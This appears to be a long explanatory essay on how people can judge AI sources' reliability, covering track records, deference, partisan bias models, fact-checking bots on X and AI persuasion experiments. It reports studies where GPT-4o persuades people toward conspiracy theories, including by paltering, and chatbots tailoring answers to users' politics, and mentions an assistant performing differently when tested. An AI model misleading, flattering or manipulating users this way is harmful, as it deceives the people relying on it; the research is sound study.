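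Suppose an AI assistant is right on 95% of the questions its user can check and 60% of those she can't. If she can check 60 of every 100 questions, she will notice three errors and miss sixteen. After a thousand questions, she will have an accurate idea of how reliable the assistant is on subjects she can check, such as train times. If she assumes it is equally reliable on everything else, she will accept about 160 false answers per thousand questions, all on subjects she can't check, where she relies on it most.

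Somebody has to check a sample of an AI assistant's answers to hard questions. A pharmacist could check eighty of its answers about medicines, and the result would be useful to every patient who asks it about them. The pharmacist should pick the questions at random from those that patients really ask. The assistant also must not be able to detect which ones she will check, or she might learn only how well it does when it is being tested.

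In some fields, answers can be checked so reliably that the source's record hardly matters. An AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. A reader has to trust that program and make sure the formal statement means what she thinks it means, but she doesn't need to trust the AI. Even a system that failed 99 times in 100 would be useful, because the checker would reject the failures.

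Research proposals, by contrast, are very hard to check, because nobody finds out whether an idea was good until somebody has spent months on it. Researchers therefore score AI judges against human opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark uses only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

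With so few pairs, a score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. By the same calculation as for the chatbots, it takes about 150 pairs to distinguish a judge who agrees with the experts 60% of the time from one who tosses a coin. The score also counts any disagreement with the experts as an error, even if the model is right. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark called SoundnessBench, with 1,099 real proposals, but they too derived its labels from reviewers' assessments. Someone choosing an AI system to consult about research ideas can use such benchmarks to find out which one agrees with experts, but not whether the experts are right.

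### Whether it takes expertise to use the evidence

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy argues that novices can't apply these criteria when they most need them. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts judging questions outside their own field, as when a virologist assesses the economics of lockdowns. Such judgements are often unreliable, and Levy sees no reason why a novice would do better when judging a dispute between experts.

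Levy argues that the criteria are hard for a novice to apply. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent, but good scientists routinely rely on one another, and only an insider can tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour. Climate sceptics may take money from industry, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants, and a novice can't easily weigh one influence against the other. In lasting disputes, both sides include people with excellent credentials. Track records can be hard to judge too. For example, a driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether her mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing.

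Levy accepts that people use these criteria and often gain knowledge from them, but he thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a fringe institute will trust its prizewinners for the same reason that someone who trusts universities will trust a professor. Watson (2025) likewise argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

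Some of this clearly applies to AI sources. The woman can't inspect what her chatbots learned from, so she can't see directly how independent they are. Even with the figures on cancer drugs, a novice can't tell from the percentages whether companies slanted the studies or paid mostly for studies of drugs they expected to do well.

Track records are less vulnerable to the objection. Levy grants that people can compare two mechanics' repairs, or see whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense. But Levy adds that when a criterion is this easy to use, people have usually used it already, so the remaining disputes are those where it doesn't help. This explains well why arguments about climate change go on for decades, but it is less convincing for AI sources, because new ones keep appearing and users haven't had time to assess them.

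Even without knowing how two chatbots were trained, a non-expert can check whether they err independently by comparing which questions each gets wrong. If each is wrong on 20 of 100 checked questions and they err independently, they should both be wrong on about four. If both are wrong on the same twelve, their agreement adds little evidence that an answer is right.

Still, Levy is right that most checking extends trust from one source to another. If the woman scores the chatbots against her pharmacist's answers, she is relying on the pharmacist. Suppose the pharmacist is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of the chatbots. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time will then agree with the pharmacist 82% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will agree 74% of the time. The woman can still tell the chatbots apart, but she will need about 170 checks instead of 80.

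Shared mistakes are more serious. If the pharmacist and the worse chatbot rely on the same outdated reference book, the chatbot gets credit for repeating the book's errors, and more checking only makes the woman surer of the wrong ranking. The same happens when somebody checks a partisan chatbot against a newspaper with the same slant. Here the objection succeeds, and better advice to novices won't help much. Levy would rather change their surroundings, so that reliable sources are easier to see and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, trade associations and regulation partly replaced personal reputation.

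### Whether an AI's verdict should replace one's own reasons

If the woman does find a chatbot with an excellent record on medicines, should she still weigh the question herself? In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines the view that she shouldn't, and calls it AI preemptionism. On this view, the answer of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended a similar view about human authorities.

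The main argument for preemptionism starts from the authority's track record. Suppose the chatbot is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the woman overrules it on 20 of them. Her accuracy improves on the chatbot's only if it was wrong on more than half of those 20. But it makes only ten mistakes, so even if her 20 include every one of them, her accuracy is still 90%. If she chooses the 20 at random, it falls to 74% on average.

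Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and people may assume that a system with such a good record has accounted for it. Deference can also keep people trusting a bad authority, and Lange thinks this is harder to notice with AI, which doesn't show hesitation or doubt as a human expert might. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own medical reasoning with an unexplained verdict no longer understands the diagnosis. This worry applies more to a system that only labels scans than to a chatbot, which will give reasons if asked, although they may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

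Lange proposes a "total evidence" view instead, on which the AI's answer is a weighty reason that the user combines with her own. In practice she defers by default, but holds back or reconsiders in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable source, human or AI, disagrees.
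- She has a reason of her own that the system probably didn't consider.

A preemptionist could accept most of this list, because bias, a poor fit with the subject and a rival authority are all reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question. The two views disagree mainly over the user's own reasons. Suppose the woman once had kidney trouble and never mentioned it, and the chatbot tells her the painkiller is safe. The chatbot may be right 90% of the time about typical patients and much less often about patients like her. She should tell it about her kidneys and ask again, which is one of the responses Lange recommends.

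Without such special knowledge, weighing the evidence properly usually gives the same answer as deferring. If the woman is right 70% of the time on her own and her errors are independent of the chatbot's, she is in the same position as the weaker chatbot in the first example. She should therefore follow the 90% chatbot when they disagree, though with less confidence than usual. Lange is right to allow exceptions, but people who find a special reason to overrule a good source on one question in five would almost certainly do better to defer every time.

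On this view, the woman with the painkiller question should defer to neither chatbot, since they contradict each other and she has no idea which is better. That is sensible advice. To use the rest of the list, she would have to know whether anyone has validated the chatbots on medicines and whether they have known biases, and Levy says novices lack that kind of knowledge. Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet the requirements for being an authority. Narrow medical-imaging systems come closest, if they have passed strict clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

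### Whether experience improves calibration

People might still learn how far to trust an AI system through ordinary use, without recording how often it is right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They had 418 British adults each judge 15 predictions by a system that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma from a photograph. For each lesion, participants saw the photograph, the system's melanoma score, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Those who estimated the system's accuracy best could earn a bonus.

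Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But they never told participants which lesions were melanomas, so people gained experience without feedback. Even with feedback, 15 cases would usually be too few to tell a 90% system from an 80% one. The team also couldn't get reliable estimates from its statistical models of calibration over time, and reported only how trust itself changed. The experiment resembles the woman's situation fairly well, since she doesn't find out who was right either, but it is weak evidence about people who do.

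The study also compared the effects of what people read beforehand and the cases they saw. Before they began, some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and some also learned that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the system's answer. Only the information about such limitations had a reliable effect, and only on ratings of individual cases. Each participant then saw one of five sets of 15 lesions. Which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the system's performance, while the introductory information explained about 3%.

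Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But the set of predictions participants saw explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which suggests that they may have trusted the system about equally however well it performed. If everyone gave the system about 70%, for example, people whose set happened to contain 70% correct predictions would look well calibrated and people with a worse set would look badly calibrated, although nobody had learned anything.

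Trust does seem to respond to seeing how a system performs. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than the accuracy figure they had read. Early impressions also influenced how people interpreted later ones, so a chatbot that happens to do well in its first week may keep a user's trust for some time after the user starts to see its mistakes.

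## Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

People who ask an AI system about politics rarely find out whether its answer was right, but they can compare the answer with what they already think. This can help them judge the system even if they are often wrong themselves, just as a fallible pharmacist can help show which of two chatbots is more accurate. In both cases, the mistakes made by the people and the AI systems must be independent of each other.

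But if someone's opinions lean to one side without their knowing it, a chatbot with the same lean will agree with them more often than its accuracy warrants. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) use a mathematical model to show that a small bias in people's own reasoning can cause large differences in which sources they trust. People in the model weigh the evidence correctly, except that they believe their own reasoning is unbiased. They don't make excuses for a favourite source or enjoy agreement for its own sake.

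### How a small bias distorts trust

In the model, a person considers a long series of public questions, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. She never sees the true answers. For each question, she has a source's report and her own reasoning. On masks, for example, her reasoning might draw on what she knows about how the disease spreads and which of her friends fell ill.

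The answers are quantities and a report can be nearly right, so the model measures *accuracy* as a correlation instead of a share of correct answers. A correlation of 1 means two things rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they move in opposite directions. A source's accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Each question also has a conservative party line, and the liberal line is its opposite. A source's slant, β, is the correlation between its reports and the conservative line. Gentzkow and colleagues focus on the case where the party line is unrelated to the truth, so a source that only repeats the party line has an accuracy of 0.

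The person's own reasoning has an accuracy, *a*, and a bias, *b*, defined in the same way. Her reasoning and the source's reports then correlate by

*a*α + *b*β

In the simplest version of the model, she doesn't observe the party line, and she knows *a* but wrongly believes that *b* is zero. She therefore attributes all the agreement to the source's accuracy, and works it out by dividing by *a*:

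perceived accuracy = α + *b*β/*a*

Suppose a right-leaning reader's reasoning correlates 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative line. She rates the accuracy of a source that only repeats that line at 0 + 0.05 × 1/0.1 = 0.5, although its true accuracy is 0. She rates a neutral source with a true accuracy of 0.4 at 0.4, so she prefers the partisan one. The table compares her ratings with those of a left-leaning reader, who has the opposite bias, and an unbiased reader.

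| Source | True accuracy | Slant | Unbiased reader's rating | Right-leaning reader's rating | Left-leaning reader's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the conservative line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Repeats the liberal line | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, mediocre | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neutral, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly good, leans right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

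A negative rating means that the reader expects the truth to lie in the opposite direction from the source's reports.

A small bias does this much damage because the reader judges sources by her own reasoning, which isn't very accurate. Even a perfect source would correlate only 0.1 with her reasoning, so the source that repeats the conservative line, with a correlation of 0.05, looks halfway to perfect. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5 and the same bias, that source would look only a tenth of the way to perfect. In the model, then, knowing more about a subject protects people even if they stay just as biased.

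Popular chatbots are much more accurate than a party mouthpiece, so the bottom two rows of the table are probably the most relevant to AI. The right-leaning reader rates the good neutral source above the mouthpiece, but she rates the source that leans right higher still, although it is less accurate than the neutral one. A reader like her may never fall for crude propaganda and still choose a somewhat less accurate chatbot because of its slant.

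The unbiased reader rates every source correctly, although her own reasoning is as poor as everyone else's. This supports the optimists, because people who are bad at answering questions can still become good at choosing sources. But they need some standard to judge by. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a person who fully trusts nothing, including her own reasoning, can never rule out that a source is useless or even reports the opposite of the truth.

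In this example, the two biased readers' ratings of each source also average out to its true accuracy. The conservative mouthpiece gets 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0, and the source that leans right gets 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. A society could therefore learn more from both camps' ratings than from either camp's alone. This works only if the camps' biases are equal and opposite. A mistake that both camps share would remain in the average.

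All these results describe what people believe after unlimited experience. The random error in a correlation measured over *n* questions is about 1/√*n*, so the reader would need about 400 questions to distinguish a perfect source from a useless one with any confidence. She would need about 80,000 to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from one of 0.04, which she must do to prefer the mouthpiece to the mediocre neutral source. Nobody follows that many public questions. People with better judgement would need fewer, but the model predicts the direction in which trust drifts more convincingly than the speed. If partisan trust in an AI system appears within months, people have probably acquired it some other way, such as from its owner's reputation or from politicians they follow.

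The reader makes other errors when she can see the party line. The right-leaning reader notices that the conservative line correlates with her own reasoning and, because she thinks her reasoning is unbiased, concludes that conservatives are usually closer to the truth. She estimates the correlation between the conservative line and the truth at 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, when it is really 0. She also now thinks the mediocre neutral source leans left, with a slant of about −0.23.

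She can also become overconfident. Suppose a source has an accuracy of 0.89 and a conservative slant of 0.45. Its reports correlate about 0.11 with her reasoning, which would be impossible if her reasoning were unbiased and had an accuracy of only 0.1. In the model, she cannot conclude that she is biased, so she decides that she is a better judge than she thought. She also ranks this source above a perfectly accurate neutral one, which correlates only 0.1 with her reasoning.

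### Diverse sources and competition

A common remedy for one-sided trust is to have people read sources from both sides. Gentzkow and colleagues find that this can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it. A reader who sees several sources can combine them, and a biased reader gives the most weight to the combination that best matches her own reasoning.

Suppose the readers in the table can choose among a perfect neutral source and two partisan ones, one on each side, whose only errors come from their slant. Gentzkow and colleagues measure disagreement between the two camps on a scale from 0 to 1. If the partisan sources are extreme, with a slant of 0.9, readers who follow only one source all choose the neutral one, and disagreement is 0. If they follow all three, each camp takes on some of its own side's slant, and disagreement rises to 0.2. If the partisan sources are milder,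 with a slant of 0.6, readers who follow only one source choose the one on their own side. Disagreement is then about 0.35, and following all three lowers it to 0.2.

Competition between sources can also increase disagreement. In the model, a source earns more when more people follow it and when they trust it more. A monopolist that faces two equally large camps does best by being perfectly accurate and neutral, because any slant that pleases one camp loses it trust in the other. When starting a rival source is cheap, some sources are neutral and others adopt the slant that each camp trusts most. For the readers in the table, the most trusted source has an accuracy of 0.89 and a slant of 0.45, and disagreement is again 0.2. If people's bias is at least as large as their accuracy, disagreement is at least 0.5.

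This result is a weak argument for having a single AI provider. The monopolist in the model stays neutral because it wants only revenue, and the model leaves out owners who would give up revenue to spread their opinions. A monopolist's mistakes would also reach everyone at once. But the result is a reason to doubt that a competitive market will by itself reward the most accurate chatbot.

People might also judge a new source by comparing it with familiar ones instead of relying on their own reasoning. *Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) models a reader who is certain, but wrong, about the slant of outlets he already knows. A man who grew up with Fox News may think it more neutral than it is. If he judges new sources against it, conservative ones also look more neutral to him than they are, and liberal ones look more extreme. If he misjudges only Fox News, and its random errors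 are as large as the variation in the truth, half of his mistake about its slant carries over to every new source. He then puts the centre in the wrong place, but he can still tell which of two new chatbots is further to the left because he misjudges both by the same amount.

### Where the model may not fit AI

In both models, a source publishes the same report for everyone, as a newspaper does. But a chatbot often has information about its user's views before it answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, through its memory and custom instructions, and then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT's answers varied with the political leaning those statements suggested. Without such statements, its answers were most similar to those it gave left-leaning users.

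Gentzkow and colleagues assume that a source's reports and a reader's reasoning are connected only through the truth and the party line. A chatbot that adapts to its user breaks this assumption, and readers could then misjudge its accuracy much more than in the original model. Suppose a chatbot has no information about the truth, but its answers correlate 0.1 with the user's own reasoning because it picks up hints from her questions. By the same formula, she will rate its accuracy at 0.1/0.1 = 1, or perfect, and so will the left-leaning reader. Averaging the two camps' ratings no longer helps, because both are wrong in the same direction.

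The model is too pessimistic in other ways. It leaves out feedback, but people find out whether an AI system's code ran or its weather forecast came true. Its sources only announce conclusions, whereas a chatbot can also give reasons and references. A reader who follows a reference to an official table of election results is no longer judging by agreement alone. And political parties take no position on most questions, including the one about the painkiller.

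The readers in the model are also certain that they are unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues show that this assumption can be relaxed, because their main results still hold if people admit to a small bias but underestimate it. They cite psychological research in which people do underestimate their own biases. AI complicates this assumption too, because after somebody has discussed rent control with a chatbot for a month, her own reasoning about it is no longer independent of the chatbot.

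People can disagree about an AI source's slant only if they have some impression of it. In research described by Stanford University's business school in 2025, Americans rated the slant of AI answers on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They saw the strongest left-wing slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. Both Democrats and Republicans ranked the models from xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of Grok, second. In the theoretical model, a biased reader thinks that neutral sources lean away from her. That could explain why Republicans saw a left-wing slant, but Democrats saw one too, so at least some of it was probably real.

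*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a different result for Grok. Its 7,434 participants rated AI answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit users. Every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives for its standard answers. Grok leaned left on some issues and right on others, and on a few issues most of the models leaned right. The two projects used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, and one asked about slant and the other about approval. A label such as "left-wing" or "right-wing" is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer a particular question.

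### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Users of the social network X can ask the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. "Is this true" became the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined the platform, according to the news site Indicator. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 fact-checking requests made to the two bots in English between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

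Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. This fits the prediction that people come to trust sources that share their politics, but it is weak evidence that they do so by comparing answers with their own opinions. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so Republicans were not choosing a bot that simply took their side. Grok may still have rated Republicans' posts more favorably than Perplexity did. But users could also have chosen Grok because its company's owner is a well-known critic of "woke" AI, which they could know without reading any of its answers.

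People can choose a source by reputation alone. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, let participants pick one of two fact-checking bots after seeing only examples of the news outlets each would consult. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the bot with left-leaning outlets, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the one with right-leaning outlets. But the bots' slant made little difference to how much their corrections changed people's minds.

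A user on X who switched between Grok and Perplexity would often have got a different verdict on the same post. Renault and colleagues found that when both bots rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other called it false, and the remaining third were milder disagreements. In a later count of 24,439 posts that users asked Grok about, *Fact-check?* (2026) found that it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. If two bots gave verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree about 34% of the time and contradict each other outright about 30% of the time, so Grok and Perplexity did clearly better than chance.

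Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Even a perfect bot would not have matched all the humans, who agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. A gap of about three points on 100 posts is too small to show which bot is better, so neither party's users clearly chose the more reliable source.

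A track record for one version of an AI system may not hold for another. Renault and colleagues gave the same posts to versions of Grok that software developers can use directly, outside X. These versions agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Someone who read that "Grok" had done well in a test could easily expect too much of the bot on X.

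Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to see how the bots' verdicts affect readers. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Some participants knew which bot had written the fact-check and others didn't. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew it came from Grok, but naming Perplexity caused no such split.

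Hiding the bot's name might therefore stop people from judging fact-checks by party, but it would also keep them from using the bot's track record, so they would have to treat good and bad bots alike. It would be better for readers to know both the bot's name and how often it has been right. We can't tell from Renault and colleagues' experiment whether a published accuracy score would outweigh what people already think of Grok.

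### What a warning about bias does

Politicians and company owners increasingly accuse AI systems of political bias, and some of these accusations may be true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how such accusations affect a chatbot's ability to correct people's mistaken beliefs. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds of messages. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

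Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than the last word. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The last group read the same text, along with facts about donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

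Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation:

| Warning | Average fall in agreement | Reduction in ChatGPT's effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 points | 28% |

The general warning had almost no effect. Participants who read the strongest warning were also less likely to give up the belief entirely (22.1%, compared with 34.4% of those who read no warning). Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally. A short accusation weakened ChatGPT's corrections, but they still changed many minds after every warning.

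People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw no warning. This could be healthy vigilance, since they engaged with ChatGPT's reasons instead of ignoring them. DiGiuseppe and Robison think it fits motivated reasoning better, with people defending their side against an opponent. The increase in arguing alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because people might argue more for either reason.

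Suppose a Republican who supports rent control learns that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then tells her that rent control doesn't work. Its lean should make the argument more convincing, because a left-leaning source has no political reason to argue against rent control. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about ChatGPT's bias weakened its corrections even after accounting for whether the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. Participants seem to have taken the warning as a reason to trust ChatGPT less in general, rather than using it to work out which answers the bias might have affected.

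The warnings were also easy to produce. Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements about Altman, who has given money to both sides. Anyone who wants to discredit a large AI company could probably find similar facts. If a warning is as easy to write about an accurate system as about an inaccurate one, it can't help people tell them apart.

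Whether such a warning helps people depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 1.20 points towards whatever it argues for, whether or not it is right, and the strongest warning cuts this to 0.86. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, it moves people towards the truth by 0.9 × 1.20 − 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.96 points on average, and the warning cuts this benefit to 0.69. If the chatbot is right only 30% of the time, it moves people away from the truth by 0.48 points on average, and the warning cuts this harm to 0.34. On these assumptions, the warning helps only if the chatbot is wrong more than half the time. If a false belief does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the warning helps whenever the chatbot is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

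Most chatbots people use today are probably right about factual questions often enough that a blanket warning would do more harm than good. But DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only a chatbot that argued for the experts' view. To find out whether warnings can protect people, researchers would have to give the same warning before conversations with a chatbot that argues for false claims, and see whether it weakens that chatbot's influence more.

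Nobody in the experiment read a warning that ChatGPT favoured their own party. Biased readers in the model need that warning most, but it might not work on them. If the right-leaning reader learns that her favourite source only repeats the conservative line, she still thinks that line correlates 0.5 with the truth, so she still rates the source 0.5 accurate. Warnings about political slant could then lower opponents' trust in a source without changing its supporters' trust.

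A warning about errors would be harder to dismiss in this way. Somebody could tell users that a chatbot got 20 of 100 questions about rent control wrong, and say which ones. In the melanoma experiment, specific information of this kind did affect people's trust. But partisans would have to accept the answer key, which requires a tester that both sides trust.

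## Whether true claims have an advantage when AI argues for them

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment argued only for what most economists believe, so the people it convinced ended up better informed. A chatbot that argued equally well for a false claim would have left them worse informed. Optimists expect chatbots to argue less well for false claims, because true claims usually have more evidence behind them. Forethought uses the term *asymmetric persuasion* for the extent to which an AI system is better at convincing people of true claims than of false ones.

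Without this asymmetry, being convinced is very little evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose the woman with the painkiller asks a chatbot to make its case, and a chatbot with the right answer would convince her 60% of the time. If a chatbot with the wrong answer would convince her only 30% of the time, being convinced doubles the odds that this one is right. If the wrong answer would also convince her 60% of the time, the odds don't change. The size of the change depends only on the ratio of the two percentages. A chatbot that convinces her 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong therefore gives her no evidence, while one that convinces her of 20% of truths and 2% of falsehoods gives her strong evidence whenever it succeeds.

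### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in many conspiracy theories, including ones about faked moon landings and vaccines. Olson, in *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, recalls that the result offered some hope that AI would be good for democracy. But the chatbot argued only against conspiracy theories, so the result could mean either that facts are persuasive or that a fluent chatbot can persuade people of most things.

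To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had the AI argue both ways. Their 2,724 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory, chosen at random, in a conversation of up to ten messages from the participant. The three experiments differed in the version of GPT-4o and the instructions it received:

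| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change in belief when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | 1,092 | −12.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Ordinary | 814 | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Ordinary, told to argue accurately | 818 | −11.2 points | +4.8 points |

In the first two experiments, the small differences between the two directions could easily be due to chance, so truth had no advantage on average. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

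The averages do not show one difference that favours truth. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 8% of those who heard arguments for it. GPT-4o persuaded many people that a conspiracy theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost completely.

Participants also rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more from it. Although this version deserved less trust, their trust in AI rose more after hearing it, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points among those who heard the case against their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because people had picked theories they half believed, so an AI that argued for the theory was agreeing with them.

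Correction worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. But conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came immediately and from people who knew exactly what the AI had said. Outside a laboratory, usually nobody knows which conversations need correcting.

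The instruction to argue accurately helped in two ways. GPT-4o failed to promote the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by arguing for the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Since belief rose by 4.8 points on average across all the conversations, it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. So roughly half of the improvement over the ordinary version came from GPT-4o arguing against the theory, and the other half came from its weaker arguments when it argued for the theory.

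Eight points is still a lot for an AI that said little that was false. An automated fact-check gave its claims an average accuracy of 90 out of 100, about the same as when it argued against conspiracies. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. For example, somebody could truthfully say that two officials met in private and that an agency later destroyed its records of the meeting, but leave out that the agency destroys all such records after five years. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find no false statements.

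An accuracy instruction also works only if whoever runs the AI system chooses to include it. It can stop an honest company's chatbot from helping a user build a case for a conspiracy theory, but a propagandist will leave it out.

### What the listener already knows

Everyone in these experiments started out unsure, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested people who often did know the answer. Participants earned money for correct answers in a quiz while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones.

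Accuracy rose by 12 points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15 when it argued for a wrong one. But people working alone got only about 30% of questions wrong, so Claude had far fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. If Claude moved people only in the direction it argued for, it corrected about 41% of the errors they would have made and spoiled about 22% of the answers they would have got right. By that measure, truth had an advantage. This may not have been because the arguments for it were better, since people who are wrong about a quiz question are often guessing and will give up their answer easily.

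*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) takes confidence into account. In its four experiments, participants answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, getting about half right, and OpenAI models then argued for a right or a wrong answer. When the AI contradicted a participant and its past record gave no clue about whether it was right, it persuaded the participant 81% of the time if its answer was right and 71% if it was wrong.

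This ten-point gap depended almost entirely on how confident people had been in their first answer. The advantage for truth was about one point among those who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to talk out of their answer. An AI that argues for a falsehood therefore has the most trouble persuading people who already know the truth, and they need the least protection. The woman with the painkiller has no firm opinion, so she would be about as easy to convince of the wrong answer as of the right one.

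One of the experiments also used human advocates. People assigned an answer to argue for convinced 65% of listeners when the answer was right and 33% when it was wrong. GPT-5 convinced 78% and 63%. If advocates are equally likely to be assigned a right or a wrong answer, a person who convinces a listener is right about 66% of the time, compared with only about 55% for GPT-5. The experiment was too small to establish that this difference is real. If it is, anyone who has learned from conversations with people how much to trust a convincing argument will trust the same argument too much when it comes from a machine.

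### Persuading people with facts, true or false

Even when a political question has no agreed answer, people usually argue about it with factual claims, which can be right or wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 British participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. An AI system then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

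The researchers gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best and moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some methods that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the models information about the listener added less than a point. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

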